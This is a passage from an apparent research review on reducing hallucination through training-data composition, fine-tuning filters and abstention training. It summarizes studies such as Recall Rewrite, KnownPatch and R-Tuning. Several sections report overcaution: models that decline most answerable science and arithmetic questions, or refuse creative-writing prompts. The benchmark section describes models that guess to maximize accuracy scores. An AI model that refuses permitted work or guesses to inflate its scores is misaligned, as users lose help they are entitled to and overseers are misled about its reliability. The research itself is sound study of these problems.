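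Removing facts has a further advantage if models need to see a fact a minimum number of times. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that learning can jump once a set of facts makes up a large enough share of the training mixture, and that the frequency needed follows a power law in model size. Spreading a fixed amount of training text over too many facts could leave all of them below the threshold. A developer who removes some facts can show the model the remaining ones more often without adding training text.

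The gain in memorized facts is a poor measure of any change in fabricated answers. Suppose a model answered all 100 questions on a test, and the new data raised its correct answers from 20 to 26. Its errors would fall only from 80 to 74. Users could also still ask about the facts that the developer had removed.

### How knowledge and hallucination develop together

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied when unequal frequencies help and when they hurt. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on artificial biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, none of which could be worked out from the others. The researchers tested the model on biographies with new wording, so it could not do well just by memorizing sentences.

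The model learned in three phases. It quickly picked up general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time while it could not connect attributes to particular people. Finally, it began to learn individual facts. The flat period was longer when the data included more people, almost in proportion to their number.

During this period the model was learning which earlier tokens to use. To name someone's employer, it has to focus attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, on the person's name. Until it does, the corrections it receives for wrong answers are spread over irrelevant words. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving a model's attention patterns at various stages of training and imposing them on a new model as it trained. With patterns taken from after the flat period, the new model skipped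 that period.

When a few people appeared very often in the data, the flat period was shorter, because the model could learn the general skill of recall from them. After that, the inequality slowed learning, since the model took longest to learn about the people who appeared least often. The best fixed distribution was therefore more unequal when there were many people or little training time. Changing the data during training worked even better. Training first on a small group of people and then on everyone equally left the model with more knowledge at the end.

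This may help explain why early repetition worked better than late repetition for GPT-2 in Miao and Kearns's experiments. However, GPT-2 had already been pretrained and could recall facts before fine-tuning began, so the cause might be different.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. The model began to give confident wrong answers about them at the same time as it began to learn facts about people in the training data. The best response would have been to use the general statistics and spread its probability over all the common birthplaces. The model was somewhat less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had seen, and an abstention method could use that difference. The researchers also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what the model had already learned, which makes it risky to add missing facts late.

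### Changing the probabilities directly

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucination to some facts appearing much more often than others in the training data, but calls changing the data's distribution "ill-advised" because it can introduce new biases. In its example of unequal frequencies, the data mention brand A's red shoes 1,000 times more often than brand B's blue ones, so a model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. The model then gives "red" a high probability for brand B's shoes and the correct answer, "blue", a low one.

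Their method first finds the false answers that a model favours. For each type of question, it uses beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable continuations at each step, to list likely answers and discard the correct one. It then pairs true answers with common false ones and trains the model to minimize

loss = −log σ(β[log(P(t)/P₀(t)) − log(P(f)/P₀(f))]) + λL

where

- P(t) and P(f) are the probabilities that the model gives to the true and false answers
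- P₀(t) and P₀(f) are the probabilities before this training
- σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1
- L is the ordinary next-token loss on the question and its true answer
- β and λ set the strength of each part.

The first part, direct preference optimization, trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities it gives to the true and false answers. The model can do this by making the false answer less likely without making the true one more likely, so the second part also trains it on the true answer.

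Liu and colleagues tested the method on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure entities. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three models answered correctly.

| Model | Before | Next-token training only | Preference training only | Both (PretrainRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05 | 29.97 | 9.67 | 37.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32 | 38.53 | 13.08 | 48.61 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.66 | 13.40 | 15.68 | 50.16 |

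For Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, ordinary training on the facts accounts for about 17 of the 25 points gained. Liu and colleagues describe this training as essentially a way to make rare knowledge more frequent, so most of the improvement comes from the kind of change they advise against. Preference training adds 8 points, but on its own it makes the model worse. The Llama results support their argument better, because extra training on the facts lowered accuracy and only the two kinds of training together raised it.

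The paper's tables also report HR, which rose from 31.60% to 66.39% for Qwen3-4B. HR here means hit ratio, not hallucination rate. It is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears anywhere among the beam search candidates, so higher is better. The gap between hit ratio and accuracy suggests that the model often has some trace of the right answer but ranks a more common one above it.

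Liu and colleagues repeated the PopQA questions three times in training and then tested the models on PopQA, and they describe no held-out questions. The scores are therefore evidence that the models memorized these answers, but not that they became more reliable about other facts. The prompt also included no invitation to decline. If Qwen3-4B answered every question, it still got 62% wrong, down from 87%.

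The model kept most of its other abilities. Its score hardly changed on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and rose on one set of mathematics problems. But it lost almost 3 points on primary-school arithmetic problems and almost 6 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues see no noticeable overall decline, though a developer of a general assistant might object to the loss on BBH.

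### Privacy and rare facts

Some developers train on medical records or other private text and want to guarantee that the model cannot reveal what any one document said. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by capping how much each example can influence the model during training and adding random noise. A number called ε measures the possible leakage, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

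Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained with privacy protection makes up replacements for rare facts instead of leaving them out. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI published after the model's pretraining data ended. They then had the model write its own versions of these newer articles from their titles, and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. On articles about AI products and related topics, this share was 37.7% without privacy protection, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. On science articles, the share fell from 56.1% without privacy protection to about 53.5% at both privacy settings. All the declines were statistically significant except the one at ε = 16 on the AI articles.

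The differences were larger when privacy protection covered pretraining. VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters and an ε of 2, scored 39.5% on the science articles, compared with 50.4% for a similar model without protection. It did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the articles. Other differences in how the models were trained could explain part of the gap, but Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma without protection, also scored about 50%. That comparison is imperfect too, because Gemma 2 has twice as many parameters.

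Repetition can partly make up for the noise. Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts about capital cities over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total, for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. Few facts in a hospital's records would recur often enough for a model to learn them this way, and a fact that does recur across many records is less likely to be private.

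Miscalibration does not always reduce hallucination. Ramesh and colleagues added noise to the counts in their bigram models, which made the models miscalibrated, and hallucination increased with the noise. Upweighting concentrates probability on statements in the training data, whereas noise spreads it over combinations that do not appear there. Privacy training also spread probability over more tokens in GPT-J.

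### Larger models and direct questions

Most of these experiments used small models or invented facts, and the bigram models generated statements without a prompt. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested a larger model that answers requests, gpt-oss-20b. In one of their chemistry experiments, they described materials that were not in its training data and asked for the formulas, allowing sixteen attempts at each. Versions trained on more one-offs produced more false formulas and more correct ones.

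The link between one-off examples and hallucination therefore extends beyond tiny models and unprompted text. The researchers counted an example as a one-off if no other material in the training set combined the same chemical elements. This test still differs from asking about someone's birthday, because chemistry makes some unseen formulas more plausible than others, and a birthday offers no such clues. Allowing sixteen attempts also encourages a model to try varied answers, which a user who asks once may not want.

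A model that generates text freely can avoid errors by sticking to common facts, but it can't do this when answering direct questions, because the user chooses the topic. Suppose a model recalls 80% of the facts in its training data, and changing how often facts appear raises this to 95%. Wrong answers to questions about those facts could fall from 20% to 5%. But if half of all questions concern facts that aren't in the data, such as last week's events or details of someone's private life, the model will still guess at those and almost always be wrong. Overall, wrong answers would fall only from about 60% to 52.5%, unless the model also learned when to decline.

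## Matching fine-tuning answers to what the model already knows

What a model does when it can't recall a fact depends partly on supervised fine-tuning, where it learns what an answer should look like.

Suppose a fine-tuning prompt asks about a little-known chemist, and the answer correctly gives her birth year, 1871, and the name of her doctoral adviser. If the base model learned these facts in pretraining, imitating the answer gives it practice in recalling them. If it didn't, nothing in its parameters connects the chemist with 1871, but training still pushes it to produce that year. After many such examples, the model learns to answer questions about obscure chemists with a specific year and name. It then makes up these details for chemists it has never read about, even though every answer in the training data was true.

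### Unknown facts in the training answers

Several researchers had suggested this by 2023. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested it on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the base model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

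- highly known (24%): the most probable answer was always right
- maybe known (23%): the most probable answer was sometimes right
- weakly known (17%): only random samples were ever right
- unknown (36%): the model never gave the right answer.

They fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown examples. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped at the point of best accuracy on separate questions, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown examples, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned all of them and they did serious harm. A simple equation fitted the test accuracy well, in percent:

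accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning the known half brings accuracy to about 40.6%, and learning the unknown half as well brings it back down to 36.4%. The model always gave an answer, so lower accuracy meant more false answers.

Fine-tuning on unknown examples also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 passes on unknown examples alone, it answered only 56% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98% after training on highly known examples. The harm extended to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

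Training on maybe-known examples gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known ones. Training on facts that a model recalls unreliably apparently helps it recall other such facts. A filter that keeps only the facts a model knows best could therefore be too strict.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that when a model can't connect training examples to anything it knows, it can still lower its training loss by learning a single "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions. With ordinary next-token training, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar training examples. If 30% of the unfamiliar people in the training data are politicians, the model should call an unfamiliar person a politician 30% of the time.

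They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. They trained one model on a set where the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on a set where half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards choosing all four letters equally often, and the second towards choosing just B and C equally often, whatever the right answer was. Developers can therefore change how a model handles unfamiliar questions by changing the answers to unfamiliar training examples, for instance to "I don't know". They can also remove these examples.

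### Filtering claims instead of whole examples

Dropping examples that are unfamiliar to the model is simple when each answer contains one fact. But real instruction data contain long answers in which most claims are familiar and a few are not, so dropping a whole answer would waste its familiar claims.

FLAME, a 2024 method, replaces human-written answers to factual prompts with the base model's own answers, on the assumption that these stay within what the model knows. But base models also hallucinate, and training on their mistakes may reinforce them.

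Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, started with human answers and removed the quarter of claims that the model was most uncertain about, as estimated from its token probabilities. GPT-4o then joined the remaining claims into new answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset full of niche knowledge. With the original answers, using all of the data instead of a tenth lowered the share of true claims in the model's biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%. With the uncertain claims removed, more data made the model more truthful, but a GPT-4o judge instructed to ignore whether its answers were true rated them less helpful.

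The damage appeared within three passes through the data, which suggests that stopping early is not enough protection when the answers are long. Wu and colleagues also tried a method called UNIT, which leaves the answers intact and trains the model to add a list of the claims it is unsure about. UNIT preserved helpfulness, but its lists scored at most 55% at picking out false claims, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. This is partly because a model can be confident about something false.

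### Testing whether the model can recall a claim

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, call this whole family of methods knowledge-aligned fine-tuning and add a new one, Recall Rewrite, which quizzes the base model instead of reading its token probabilities. It works as follows:

1. A stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, splits each human-written answer into single claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions.
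2. It writes five questions about each factual claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. gpt-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw a supporting answer and at most two draw a contradicting one.
6. gpt-5-mini rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

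One human-written answer in the data gives dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, generated 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The method therefore deleted the correct 85% figure and left the rest of the answer unchanged. For another question, all ten of the base model's answers attributed a line from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to U2. Nothing useful remained in the training answer after deletion, so the method replaced it with a refusal.

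The researchers applied the method to 3,468 prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection. Qwen 3 4B could recall 79% of the roughly 40,000 factual claims. The method turned 302 answers into refusals. The gpt-5-mini calls cost $44. At the same rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700, plus the cost of running the base model.

The sorting is sometimes wrong. In nine of ten answers, the base model correctly gave 1596 as the year when the capital of Poland-Lithuania moved to Warsaw. But the questions also asked for the city, and three of them got the wrong city in response, so the claim failed the test. About a fifth of the deleted claims had no contradicting answer. In a few cases, gpt-5-mini wrote a refusal even though no claim had failed. In one prompt, the user said that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had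 eaten pizza. The rewritten answer was that there was not enough information.

### What happened to the biographies

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on several versions of the data and asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people. They also tested their own method, Evidence Rewrite, in which the base model writes the answer and a check against Wikipedia removes unsupported claims. The numbers of false claims in the table are calculated from the two columns beside them.

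| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | Supported share | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Uncertain claims removed (Wu's filter) | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

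Recall Rewrite's FActScore is more than twice that of standard fine-tuning, but this version of the measure counts a refusal as fully supported. The 252 refusals contribute 50 of the 76 points. The model also gave half as many correct claims as it did with standard fine-tuning.

Comparing the models on the same people better shows how much the answers themselves improved. For the 248 people whom both models described, the standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims rose from 49% to 56%. Most of the rise from 36% to 56% in the table came from the Recall Rewrite model declining to write about the people the standard model got most wrong.

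Most of those refusals were justified. The standard model had described 248 of the people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe, and in 224 of those descriptions, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish pop singer. The refusals were less accurate on WildHalu, a second test on 500 varied entities. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe the anti-clotting drug Lovenox, for instance, although all 21 of the standard model's claims about it were correct.

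Wu's simpler filter removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims and half of the true ones. On these figures, Recall Rewrite is the better choice if the harm from a false claim is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a true one. Most readers of biographies would probably put the harm above that level, but a student collecting leads to check might put it lower.

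Other abilities changed little. The average score on tests of coding, arithmetic, instruction-following and common misconceptions fell by 0.9 points. But the model refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, which didn't call for factual accuracy.

In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had already found FLAME disappointing. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B, it raised the biography FActScore from 25.0 to 27.5 but cut accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions from 64% to 54%. Training only on known examples did better, with 28.2 and 65%. The gains were smaller on two Mistral models. For long answers, the researchers estimated what the model knew from the number of visits to a Wikipedia page, which is much cruder than quizzing the model. Both methods still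 left Llama less accurate on biographies than it was before fine-tuning, when it scored 33.1.

### The same refusals among different answers

Recall Rewrite both removes unknown claims and adds 302 refusals, so the table cannot show why it makes a model decline so often. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a further test on Qwen 3 4B. Every training set had the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers, and the sets differed only in what share of the factual claims in those other answers were known.

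| Known share in training answers | Refusals, out of 500 biographies | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Refusal examples had almost no effect on the biographies when the other training answers contained many claims the model didn't know. Kang and colleagues' blind-guess explanation would predict something like this. A model trained on both refusals and confident details for unfamiliar questions learns a mixture of the two, but it learns mainly to refuse such questions if the confident details are all familiar.

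This is some of the best evidence that the composition of fine-tuning data affects fabrication, because the number of refusals can't explain the difference. But refusals also matter. In another run, the researchers kept all the rewritten answers from the full Recall Rewrite data but cut the refusal examples from 302 to 100. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its supported share was 43.9%. That is slightly worse than Wu's filter, which also produced far more supported claims. So Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies depends on combining known-only answers with many refusal examples, which are a form of abstention training.

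The training sets differed in more than their share of known claims. Answers averaged 16.5 claims in the fully known set, 13.8 in the mixed set and 12.6 in the unknown set, because unknown claims were scarcer. Known and unknown claims probably also differ in how specific they are. The test used one base model and one dataset, and no training set had a share of known claims between 50% and 100%. Since 50% was hardly better than 0%, developers who remove only some of the unknown claims might gain very little, but the test doesn't show how many they would need to remove.

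### Comparison with later training stages

Developers usually follow fine-tuning with further training stages, which can also reduce fabrication. Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen 3 4B refused to write 243 of the 500 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made more than twice as many supported claims (6,100). Alibaba used far more data and several more stages, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference.

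The developers of OLMo 3 7B published a version after each training stage, so the stages can be compared. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 31% of its claims were supported. Preference training raised refusals to 200 and the share of supported claims to 46%. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised them further, to 229 and 52%. The number of supported claims rose slightly overall, from 4,638 to 4,860.

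When Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to the same base model, the resulting model refused to write 120 biographies, and 47% of its claims were supported. It made 30% fewer supported claims than the model given their own standard fine-tuning. The later stages therefore did better on biographies by both measures. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, at 83%, compared with 77% to 79% for the official versions, but it made 7% fewer supported claims than the final official version.

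The official versions learned from different data, so this comparison isn't controlled. It still shows that other methods can produce large improvements, sometimes larger than those from changing the fine-tuning answers. Nobody has yet tested whether the gains add up when a developer uses both.

### Training on the model's own text

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports much better results from filtering a model's own writing before training on it, although FLAME's results might suggest that such writing is poor training material. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford had three models write ten biographies for each of about 7,200 people, and split the texts into claims. They removed doubtful claims either by checking them against Wikipedia or by using a probe that they had trained on the model's activations for text about 250 other people. They then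 turned the remaining claims into new biographies and fine-tuned each model on its own set.

For Mistral-7B, tested on people outside the training data, the results were:

| Training text | Supported share | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|
| Openings of Wikipedia articles | 54.9% | 26.9% |
| Own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 28.5% |
| Own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 27.6% |
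| Own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 29.3% |

The models declined to answer about equally often, so refusals can't explain the 22-point gap between the first and last rows. Length can't explain it either, because the researchers kept the same number of claims in corresponding training texts. The probe accepted more false claims than the Wikipedia check did, yet training on the probe's selection produced the more accurate model. True claims that were unfamiliar to the model seem to have done more harm than false ones that were familiar. The claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be less detailed, which may have taught the model to make safer statements.

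The order was similar for Google's Gemma and for Llama 2, although the probe did no better than the Wikipedia check when Llama 2 summarised the plots of books and films. The improvement also carried over from one subject to another. Training Mistral on biographies raised the supported share of its plot summaries from 14% to 60%. The summaries were as long as before, and Mistral declined only 2.5% of the requests for them.

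The biographies became much shorter. Before this training, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, roughly 19 of them true. Afterwards it made between 10 and 11, about 8 of them true. The training removed nearly all of the roughly 44 false claims, but also more than half of the true ones.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also warns that a model trained on its own text gains no new knowledge. If its pretraining data covered some groups of people poorly, it may learn to decline questions about them disproportionately often. The method also needs some checked text to train the probe, and a developer has to trust the probe's judgments, which are hard to inspect. These requirements make it a less obvious example of the simple, interpretable data method that Miao and Kearns had in mind, even though it only changes the training set.

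### Damage to existing memories

The explanations so far treat fabrication as a habit that a model learns from its training answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that fine-tuning on new facts also damages the model's knowledge of old ones. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

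They first repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown examples. As the model learned the unknown examples, its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Without the unknown examples, accuracy ended at 96%.

They then taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points when the invented places had blended names, and by at most 4 when they had codes. Neither learning to answer beyond its knowledge nor a shortage of storage space would alone explain this difference, since in both cases the model had to store a million facts about places that were entirely new to it.

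The researchers also mixed pieces of code into the invented names to vary how closely they resembled real city names. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, by 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixed names, and by 10.3 for the most city-like ones. The more similar a name's activations were to those of real cities before fine-tuning, the more the model forgot.

A simple model of memory gives the same order. It represents each subject and each answer as a vector, a list of numbers, and stores facts by linking the two. When the model learns that a new subject has answer a, the score of answer y for an old subject changes by

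η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_new · k_old)

where

- η is the size of the training step
- u_y and u_a are the vectors for the two answers
- ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current prediction
- k_new and k_old are the vectors for the two subjects.

The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. If Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, training the model on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. After enough such changes, Greece scores higher than Italy. The total interference grows with the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap, so doubling the overlap has as much effect as quadrupling the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues offer this as a qualitative account, which predicts which facts do more damage but not how much more.

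Their evidence for forgetting is strong, but it doesn't rule out a learned habit of guessing. All their test questions were about facts the model had once known, whereas most of the biographies that Recall Rewrite declined were of people the model knew little about. A model might also learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name without extending the habit to strings of code. The same training run could easily produce errors about Milan through forgetting and errors about obscure archers through guessing.

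This difference matters because a developer can prevent forgetting without removing anything from the data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known examples and saved a frozen copy. They then continued training on all the examples, penalising the model for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. This technique, self-distillation, reduced the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the parameters worked much less well.

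If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, a developer can fine-tune only its attention layers. In a test of this approach, the model learned the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on facts it already knew.

Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. An automatic judge rated the self-distilled model's answers slightly higher than the standard model's, and the attention-only model's slightly lower. Alpaca contains far fewer isolated new facts than the artificial sets, and standard fine-tuning caused a correspondingly small net loss of 2.6 points from the model's starting accuracy.

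### Adding familiar examples at the end

Checking every claim in a large dataset takes a lot of work, and a developer may want the model to learn some of the new material. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tried a less laborious approach called KnownPatch, which ends training with a small batch of examples the model already knows.

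The experiment used 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. Qwen2.5-1.5B was first trained on the facts about 2,000 of them, so that it was clear which facts were known. Half of these 2,000 people were used for training questions and half for testing. The other 1,000 supplied the unknown facts.

Unknown facts did the most damage when they made up all the training examples in a category. When all the training questions about birth years concerned unknown people, accuracy on known birth years fell from 55% to 25%, while accuracy on the other three attributes fell by a few points at most. A small number of unknown examples did much more harm if the training data contained no known examples of the same kind. A developer with limited time might therefore do better to include some known facts in every type of question than to look for every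 unknown one.

The researchers tested KnownPatch on the worst case, in which all the earlier training facts were unknown. They added a final batch of known examples amounting to 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. With 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and on real questions based on Wikidata it was slightly higher. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data worked less well, so the order mattered. Even a 5% patch clearly beat shuffling. The method also helped with categories the final batch didn't include, which suggests it does more than remind the model of particular facts.

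Dang and colleagues think that the final batch of known examples restores the model's attention to the person's name. Training on unknown facts made the model draw less information from the name and more from the surrounding words, and the known examples reversed this. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs also reduced errors in the category the model had learned from unknown facts. On the Wikidata questions, however, errors fell even though attention to the names dropped further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

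KnownPatch is easy to add to an existing training run, since the developer needs to identify only a small set of facts that the model already recalls. But all of the test questions were about facts that the models had already seen in training. A model that retains its knowledge of Milan may still invent a birthplace for a person it has no information about, and a final batch of correct answers does not train it to decline such questions.

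## Training a model to say that it does not know

A model asked about something it has never read about can avoid making up an answer only by declining to answer. Developers can teach this with example answers or with rewards, but a model that has learned it often scores lower on standard tests.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Most benchmarks measure accuracy, which gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, however uncertain the model is, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

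"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) and SWE-bench (programming). Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade each response from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations.

These scores matter because developers use them to choose between versions of a model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues expect new hallucination tests to change little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They identify an incentive but do not measure how much of any model's guessing it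 explains.

### When a model should answer

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers, as some school exams do. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than t, so the model should answer only then. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.2 points and should answer.

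Ordinary accuracy corresponds to t = 0, and the net score used in AA-Omniscience to t = 0.5. In the earlier comparison of three imaginary models, the cautious model C overtook B once the penalty for a wrong answer was about 6.7 times the reward for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of about t = 0.87.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. A good model would then guess freely in a quiz and abstain often when the stakes are high.

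The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points, the technique improved every model's score. It also raised scores when there was no penalty, but the researchers had changed it in that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers, so that result is not evidence about abstention.

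The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the technique, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Stating the penalty is of limited use if a model cannot estimate how likely it is to be right.

### Teaching by example

R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method from 2024, uses a model's own test results to choose which questions it should learn to decline. The developer tests the model on a set of questions with known answers, replaces the answer to each question it got wrong with "I don't know", and leaves the other correct answers in place. The developer then fine-tunes the model on this relabelled set.

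Training a model to say that it does not know reduces errors, but models trained this way often refuse questions they could have answered. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B using Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. Wrong answers there fell from 55% to 18% of all questions, and right answers fell from 39% to 25%. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test that was not part of the training, the model declined 88% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 82% to 10%. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a model trained on factual questions. The model declined 91% of a set of school arithmetic problems, though it had solved 83% of the set before the training.

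The labels are partly to blame. A model can get a question right by luck, or get it wrong because it put the answer in the wrong format. Two questions that the model knows equally well can then end up with opposite labels, and it has no consistent rule to learn. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, deal with this by dropping borderline cases. Their method, GeoDe, works as follows:

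1. The model answers 10,000 trivia questions, and the researchers train a probe to predict from its activations whether each answer is right.
2. For each of the remaining questions they calculate (w · x + b)/‖w‖, where x is the model's activations and w and b are the probe's parameters. A positive number means that the probe expects a right answer, and numbers near zero mark borderline cases.
3. They keep the quarter of the questions farthest from zero and discard the rest.
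4. They fine-tune the model to give the correct answer where the number is positive and "I don't know" where it is negative.

An and colleagues score how well a model answers the questions it originally got right and how well it declines the others, then combine the two into one score out of 100. On TriviaQA, GeoDe scored 77.1 with Llama-3-8B and 77.6 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 74.4 and 75.0 for R-Tuning. On three other question sets, it gained about 5 points with Llama and 0.5 to 3 with Qwen. Using the probe's labels without discarding anything gave 75.7 with Llama and 73.3 with Qwen on TriviaQA. The Qwen score is below R-Tuning's, so the whole improvement for Qwen comes from dropping the borderline cases.

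Dropping them may have a drawback that this score does not measure. Gekhman and colleagues found that facts a model recalls only some of the time were the best training examples for overall accuracy, and GeoDe probably removes these facts.

### Rewarding right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently

Reinforcement learning needs no fixed labels for which questions to decline. Wei and colleagues use a method called GRPO, which has the model produce a group of responses to each question and makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage:

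advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

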